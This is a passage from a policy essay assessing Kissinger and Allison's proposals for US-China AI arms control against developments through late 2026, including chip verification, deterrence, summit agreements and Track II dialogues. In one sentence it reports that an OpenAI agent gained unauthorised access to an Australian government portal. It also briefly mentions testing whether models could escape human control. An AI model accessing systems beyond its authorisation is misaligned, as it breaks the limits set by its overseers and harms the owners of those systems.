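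*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 hardware mechanisms and found that the ones a treaty would need most are the least mature. Meters built into chips, for example, would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to reach enough chips. If work began in 2026, the meters would reach enough chips between about 2031 and 2034, well after the five years that worried Kissinger and Allison.

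Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) write in *How to Catch a GPU* that hidden chips are a harder problem than known ones. If inspectors doubt what a known site is doing, they can have its power cut. New chips are fairly easy to follow because few companies can make them. But of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips, Epoch AI had traced only 15.7 million to an owner. It had identified the buildings that held 15 percent of the chips, though it looked only for large buildings. Satellites reliably find data centres above 10 megawatts, which is enough power for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. DeepSeek reported using about 2,000 similar chips to train the model on which it built R1.

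Research can be done on an even smaller scale. Inspectors could review the code and data on monitored chips, but *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) concedes that this would not stop a government from developing better methods in a secret data centre. So Kissinger and Allison were right that the ideas behind AI are hard to monitor, but too pessimistic about monitoring the largest training runs.

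Nuclear negotiators had a similar problem, so they set limits on what they could observe. The 1972 agreement covered missile launchers, which satellites could count, and left out warheads, which they couldn't. Both countries then put several warheads on each missile. A limit on large training runs would be open to the same kind of evasion, because better methods get more capability from the same number of chips. The limit would still slow the leading companies and give each government some warning.

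Inspection also creates political problems. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, while Washington wanted seven. They failed to agree, and the treaty left out underground tests, which were the kind that needed inspectors. Daley expects a worse version of this dispute over AI. Records detailed enough to expose a forbidden training run could also reveal how a laboratory works and which sites serve the military. If a government withholds them for that reason, its rival becomes more suspicious and asks for more. Daley therefore suggests a smaller bargain in which each country declares its largest training runs in advance but remains free to carry them out.

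### Restraint without MAD

Mutual assured destruction gave both superpowers a reason to accept limits, since neither could hope to win a nuclear war. AI has no settled equivalent. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed one in "Superintelligence Strategy" in March 2025, five years after Schmidt and Allison wrote that the United States must win the AI race. They expect that a superpower would threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival turn a lead into permanent dominance, and that the fear of sabotage would hold both countries back. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction.

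Three RAND analysts, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), examined the idea in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. One of them later wrote in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the threat "just isn't credible", since neither country could carry it out without using nuclear weapons. Timing is also a problem, because sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds, whereas nuclear retaliation follows an attack that everyone can see. Each country would need to know how far the other had got, which AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues is harder than the proposal assumes. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that capable states would probably make such threats anyway, and that the right measures could make the situation stable. States may well threaten sabotage, but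 deterrence that depends on guessing a rival's progress is much less stable than MAD.

Kissinger and Allison's better reply is that the superpowers found common interests "even before MAD". This reply is weaker than it seems, because by 1962 the United States already expected to lose tens of millions of people in a nuclear war. Both countries were vulnerable when they made the early agreements, though their arsenals were far from equal. The United States and China are vulnerable to each other's nuclear weapons today, which limits what either could do with a lead in AI. Whether that limit is enough depends on how large the lead could become. Daley points out that a country expecting AI to give it a lasting monopoly has little reason to warn its rival of anything.

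### Whether China would keep an agreement

Dodge and Hochberg, writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, expect China to cheat on an AI treaty. They cite its conduct under trade agreements and the Soviet Union's poor record on arms control. American courts would hold American companies to a treaty, they argue, while the Chinese Communist Party could let its own companies ignore it. They also argue that China would gain by slowing everyone else because it is behind. In a section that they say an AI model largely wrote, they add that nobody can inspect or cap computing time and model weights. Instead of a treaty, they want the United States to deny China chips, software and talent.

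Moscow had a bad record of keeping arms control treaties, but it complied better where inspectors or satellites could check. The Soviet Union broke the ban on biological weapons, which had no inspections. It also broke the treaty on missile defences by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, which American satellites found in 1983, and Moscow admitted the violation in 1989. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which provided for on-site inspections, the two countries destroyed almost 2,700 missiles. Those inspections ended in 2001, and the Russian missile that Washington later called a violation came afterwards. This record suggests that an AI treaty would be about as reliable as its verification, whatever Beijing's intentions.

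Denying China chips depends on verification too. Dodge and Hochberg themselves describe how restricted chips leak, including a fraud case in Singapore and at least eleven Chinese organisations that sought access through cloud services. To stop this, American officials would have to know where chips are and who is using them. Methods that check the location of exported chips could also help to monitor a future agreement, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026). Anyone who relies on tracking chips for export controls cannot consistently say that inspectors could never track them under a treaty.

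Ferguson sees the same Chinese weakness but draws the opposite conclusion. The Soviet Union put off arms talks until it had caught up, but he thinks China needs talks now because it is exposed to an American cyberattack. He compares the present with the years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the bomb. He fears that without reassurance, Beijing may move first and take control of Taiwan, which makes nearly all of the most advanced chips. He therefore wants détente, a deliberate easing of the rivalry, based on AI arms control.

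Gromyko's refusal suggests that weakness does not necessarily make a country willing to negotiate. Ferguson's fear of a Chinese move on Taiwan is also speculative. But he identifies a problem that Dodge and Hochberg leave out, which is that Taiwan's factories become more valuable to Beijing the more successfully the United States denies China chips.

### Agreeing before the weapons exist

*Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, July 2026) responds to the problem of speed by proposing restraint before armed forces have adopted a technology and come to depend on it. That April, the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies brought more than 100 people from governments, AI companies, universities and weapons laboratories to Asilomar in California, where biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the risks of genetic engineering. The organisers afterwards published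 seven principles, including that humans must keep meaningful control over any decision to use nuclear weapons and that AI developers must help to anticipate risks.

The principles address two of the differences Kissinger and Allison describe, since companies take part and nobody has to wait for a treaty. They also do not require counting anything, because they concern what AI may do near nuclear and biological weapons. But they are voluntary, and companies under commercial pressure may drop them. Shaw and colleagues, who plan a second conference for April 2027, acknowledge that many AI companies and investors do not yet regard nuclear and biological restraint as their responsibility.

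## What they asked governments to do, and what has been done since 2023

Kissinger and Allison thought the United States and China had only a narrow window in which to set limits on AI together. In *The Path to AI Arms Control* they made five requests:

1. Every company able to train new models, and every group developing them, should have a team that analyses the human and geopolitical implications of its commercial work.
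2. The president and Congress should set up a national commission of nonpartisan former leaders from business, Congress, the military and the intelligence agencies. It should propose mandatory safeguards, including continuous assessment of the computing power needed to train models like GPT-4, and tests for extreme risks before a company releases a new model.
3. Presidents Biden and Xi should talk privately. Each should explain how he personally assesses the risks of AI, what his country is doing to prevent catastrophic uses, and how it makes sure its companies don't export risks.
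4. The two presidents should create a joint advisory group of AI scientists and other experts. Its model would be the Track II dialogue, in which experts from two countries meet without formally representing their governments.
5. Later, governments should negotiate an international framework, beginning with the countries that have advanced AI programmes, and set up an agency comparable to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities.

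Much of this was already under way when the article appeared in October 2023, so it is hard to credit the article with what followed.

### Company teams and a national commission

The leading companies already employed people to study the dangers of their models. Anthropic had published a policy in September 2023 that tied stronger safeguards to signs of dangerous capabilities. Two weeks after the article, OpenAI announced a team to test for catastrophic risks, and Google DeepMind published a framework similar to Anthropic's in May 2024.

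These teams mostly examine whether a model could help someone build a weapon or could escape human control. Kissinger and Allison wanted something broader that also covered how a company's products affect relations between countries. OpenAI had a team that came closer to this, advising on how ready the company and the world were for much more capable AI, but disbanded it in October 2024. Such teams are a weak safeguard for the national interest because their own companies can dissolve them.

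A bipartisan bill for a national AI commission was already before the House of Representatives in June 2023, but it expired in January 2025 without passing. House leaders instead appointed 24 sitting members to a task force, which published its recommendations in December 2024.

Biden introduced some mandatory safeguards in an executive order of 30 October 2023. Companies training models above a very high threshold of computing power had to tell the government and share the results of their safety tests. Owners of the largest computing clusters had to report them. This reporting was close to the continuous assessment that Kissinger and Allison wanted, but they did not prompt the order, which the White House had announced in July that it was preparing. The order gave officials no power to block a release, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025.

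In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily agreed to give the US government's AI Safety Institute access to major models for testing before release. The testing continued under Trump, whose administration kept the institute and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

Trump signed his own order in June 2026. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents it as a way to strengthen cybersecurity, protect critical infrastructure and keep the United States ahead in AI. In September he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

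In September 2025 California passed a law requiring the largest AI developers to publish their methods for assessing catastrophic risks, summarise the results when they release a new model, and report serious safety incidents to the state. It took effect the following January. California can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its own published policy. But the law does not set a standard that models have to meet, so a company with a weak policy can easily comply.

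### Biden and Xi, 2023 and 2024

Biden and Xi met near San Francisco on 15 November 2023, during the Asia-Pacific summit that Kissinger and Allison had suggested as the occasion. They agreed that their governments should hold talks on AI. Kissinger had seen Xi in Beijing that July and may have had some influence, but no public evidence connects the article to the agreement. Neither government disclosed whether the presidents discussed the three questions.

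The talks took place in Geneva in May 2024 and covered AI risks and global governance, according to Fudan University. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese about American restrictions on their AI industry. Technology specialists from the White House and State Department led the American delegation, while the head of the Chinese foreign ministry's North American department led the Chinese one. That difference suggests Beijing saw the meeting mainly as part of its relations with Washington. The two sides issued no joint statement and set no date for a second round.

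Biden and Xi did agree on one limit in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was an easy commitment, since neither government was known to be planning to give that decision to a machine. The statement also doesn't cover software that detects an attack or advises a commander, even though bad information from such software could lead a human to order a launch. Still, the agreement was some progress, because China had suspended nuclear arms talks with the United States four months earlier.

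### The agreement of September 2026

The two governments did not hold another dialogue on AI until the second year of Trump's second term. He and Xi agreed to one in Beijing in May 2026, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. Trade negotiators held the first session in September, during economic talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

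Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who also handles tariffs, led the American effort. This could help, because the same officials could offer China better access to chips in return for restraint in AI. But a trade dispute could also halt the safety talks.

Neither government had shown much enthusiasm for limits. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that September for stricter regulation of the most advanced AI, which he thought would require cooperation with China. Trump called fears about AI a "sick conspiracy" to give China an advantage, while Chinese leaders and state-backed media accused Amodei of fearmongering to help the United States, according to ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Each government suspected that talk of restraint was a trick to help its rival, the kind of misreading that Allison expects between a rising and a ruling power.

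Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists the results. Its three-sentence item on AI establishes a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House's version is almost the same, but it uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", and says the next exchange will take place "by" November.

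Neither version limits what a company may build or what a government may do with it. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report through the channel, or what each country would have to tell the other. By mid-November the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

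In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal. A US duty to report AI incidents to China might cover a case like this, or only incidents that threaten China directly. If the duty is broad, American officials would be telling a rival about weaknesses in the best American models. Under a narrow duty, China might learn of a dangerous failure only after one of its own models had failed in the same way.

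Washington and Moscow faced a similar problem with nuclear accidents. Their 1963 hotline let them exchange messages but did not require either side to use it. In 1971 they agreed on what they had to report, including any unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. Reporting requirements could likewise be added to an AI channel after it is set up, although eight years would be a long wait.

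A channel also works only if someone answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. At the Washington summit, the two militaries agreed to address this problem in a separate memorandum on crisis communication, to be concluded "as soon as possible". This is close to what Allison had recommended at Davos in January.

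Analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) thought the summit was useful even without a major breakthrough, because the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating. That seems fair, provided the groups meet.

### Shenzhen

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the dialogue to include an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange could be valuable because the two countries test for different things. Since August 2023 China has required a security assessment before companies offer chatbots to the public, but it mainly covers what the chatbots say, especially about politics. American testers focus more on whether models can help with cyberattacks and weapons. But tests for dangerous capabilities also reveal what a model can do, and each government will want to keep some of that secret.

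The talks were still due on 17 November, according to EconoTimes, and no report of a November session had appeared by early December. Trump and Xi discussed AI themselves when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during another Asia-Pacific summit.

Bessent announced the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying first that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version could require a person to approve each strike, while under the second a general could approve a campaign and leave software to choose every target.

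The Chinese account does not make clear which he meant. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should work together to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control. The account does not mention an agreement on military AI. The Lima statement was narrower, but both governments had confirmed it. Beijing has not done the same for Shenzhen, so Bessent's word is the only evidence that China agreed there to a limit on its armed forces.

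Competition over AI continued throughout. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved after Shenzhen. Bessent said that this competition would not affect the agreement on military AI. If that is right, the two countries are doing roughly what Kissinger and Allison recommended, although so far they have agreed only on the easiest subjects. They have not agreed to limit the pace of AI development, a subject Sullivan had doubted China was ready to discuss.

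Allison had said in June, at the Dalian session transcribed by the World Economic Forum, that Trump and Xi might meet four times in 2026, in Beijing, Washington, Shenzhen and Miami. He said this had not happened before. He welcomed the phrase they had adopted in Beijing, "constructive strategic stability", but called it "a pointer, not all filled out". He thought that, at best, the two governments could end the year sharing his view that they are rivals who need each other. But he said that if he had to bet, he would bet on a catastrophic war within the next generation.

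Trump and Xi had held three of the four meetings by early December, and the fourth was due in Miami in the middle of the month. In Shenzhen they agreed to draw up an action plan for "constructive strategic stability", so six months after adopting the phrase they still had to spell out what it meant.

### Scientists and former officials

Americans and Chinese were holding Track II dialogues before the article was published. The best known on military AI began in October 2019, when the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy in Beijing brought together former officials, retired officers and technical experts. The American side was led by John Allen, a retired Marine general and then president of Brookings, and the Chinese side by Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister.

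Allen and Fu described the discussions in two essays in December 2020. The participants had considered which targets should be off limits to weapons that use AI, how to keep attacks proportionate, and how much humans should supervise these weapons. In 2024 the group published a glossary with American and Chinese interpretations of AI terms.

The glossary that came out of five years of meetings matters because unclear terms can make an agreement almost meaningless. The Pentagon counts a weapon as autonomous if, once switched on, it can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. In 2018 China proposed banning autonomous weapons, but defined them so narrowly that a weapon would qualify only if, among other things, nobody could stop it after launch. Hardly any military would want such a weapon. If Washington and Beijing each applied their own definition to what Bessent announced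 after Shenzhen, China could keep its promise while using weapons that the Pentagon would call autonomous.

The Brookings and Tsinghua group discussed human supervision several years before the Lima statement, so experts had prepared the subject before their governments took it up. This doesn't establish that the group influenced the two presidents. Soviet and American scientists did something similar at the Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957. During the 1960s, American participants argued to sceptical Soviet colleagues that missile defences would speed up the arms race, years before a treaty limited those defences.

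Another series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, includes more of the scientists whom Kissinger and Allison wanted to involve. It began in England in October 2023, the month their article appeared. Its participants have included Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Andrew Yao of China, who have both won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. In Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, and that none should help people build weapons of mass destruction.

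Neither group is what Kissinger and Allison asked for, because neither reports to the presidents. Their design was also awkward, because they wanted the presidents to create the advisory group on a model in which governments do not formally endorse the members. Unofficial experts can discuss ideas that no diplomat could safely raise, but presidents can ignore them. The presidents would listen to members they had chosen, but those members would probably be more careful about what they said. The difference between official and unofficial experts is smaller in China, because experts there usually need official approval to join such talks.

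### An agency like the IAEA

The wider international discussion began well. On 1 November 2023, at a summit in Britain that Kissinger and Allison had mentioned, the United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union declared that the most advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. In 2024 the United States and China each backed the other's resolution on AI at the United Nations.

By 2025 the United States and China disagreed about who should govern AI. That August, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue between governments. A month later, an American official told the UN that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to control AI centrally. China had proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI, based in Shanghai, but neither it nor the UN initiatives were designed to carry out inspections.

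Kissinger and Allison expected an international AI agency to come after national measures and talks between scientists. The nuclear precedent suggests that it would not have to wait for a treaty. The IAEA opened in 1957, eleven years before the Nonproliferation Treaty gave it its most important work. An AI agency could also start small, for example by collecting incident reports from many countries, and take on inspections once the methods for verifying an agreement had improved.

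When Allison spoke about AI in Dalian, he gave countries other than the United States and China only a small role. He called those two "makers" and everyone else "takers". He predicted that the Europeans would write rules too late to matter, because anyone who wants to use a model has to get it from one of the two makers. Margery Kraus, the founder of the consulting firm APCO, disagreed at the same session. She said that other countries adapt American and Chinese models to their own needs, and that the makers will learn from the results.

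In that remark, Allison also underestimates what customers can demand. Since August 2025, European Union law has required developers, including American and Chinese companies, to evaluate the most capable models they sell there for large-scale risks. Kissinger and Allison had wanted the US government to require such tests, but the EU did so first.
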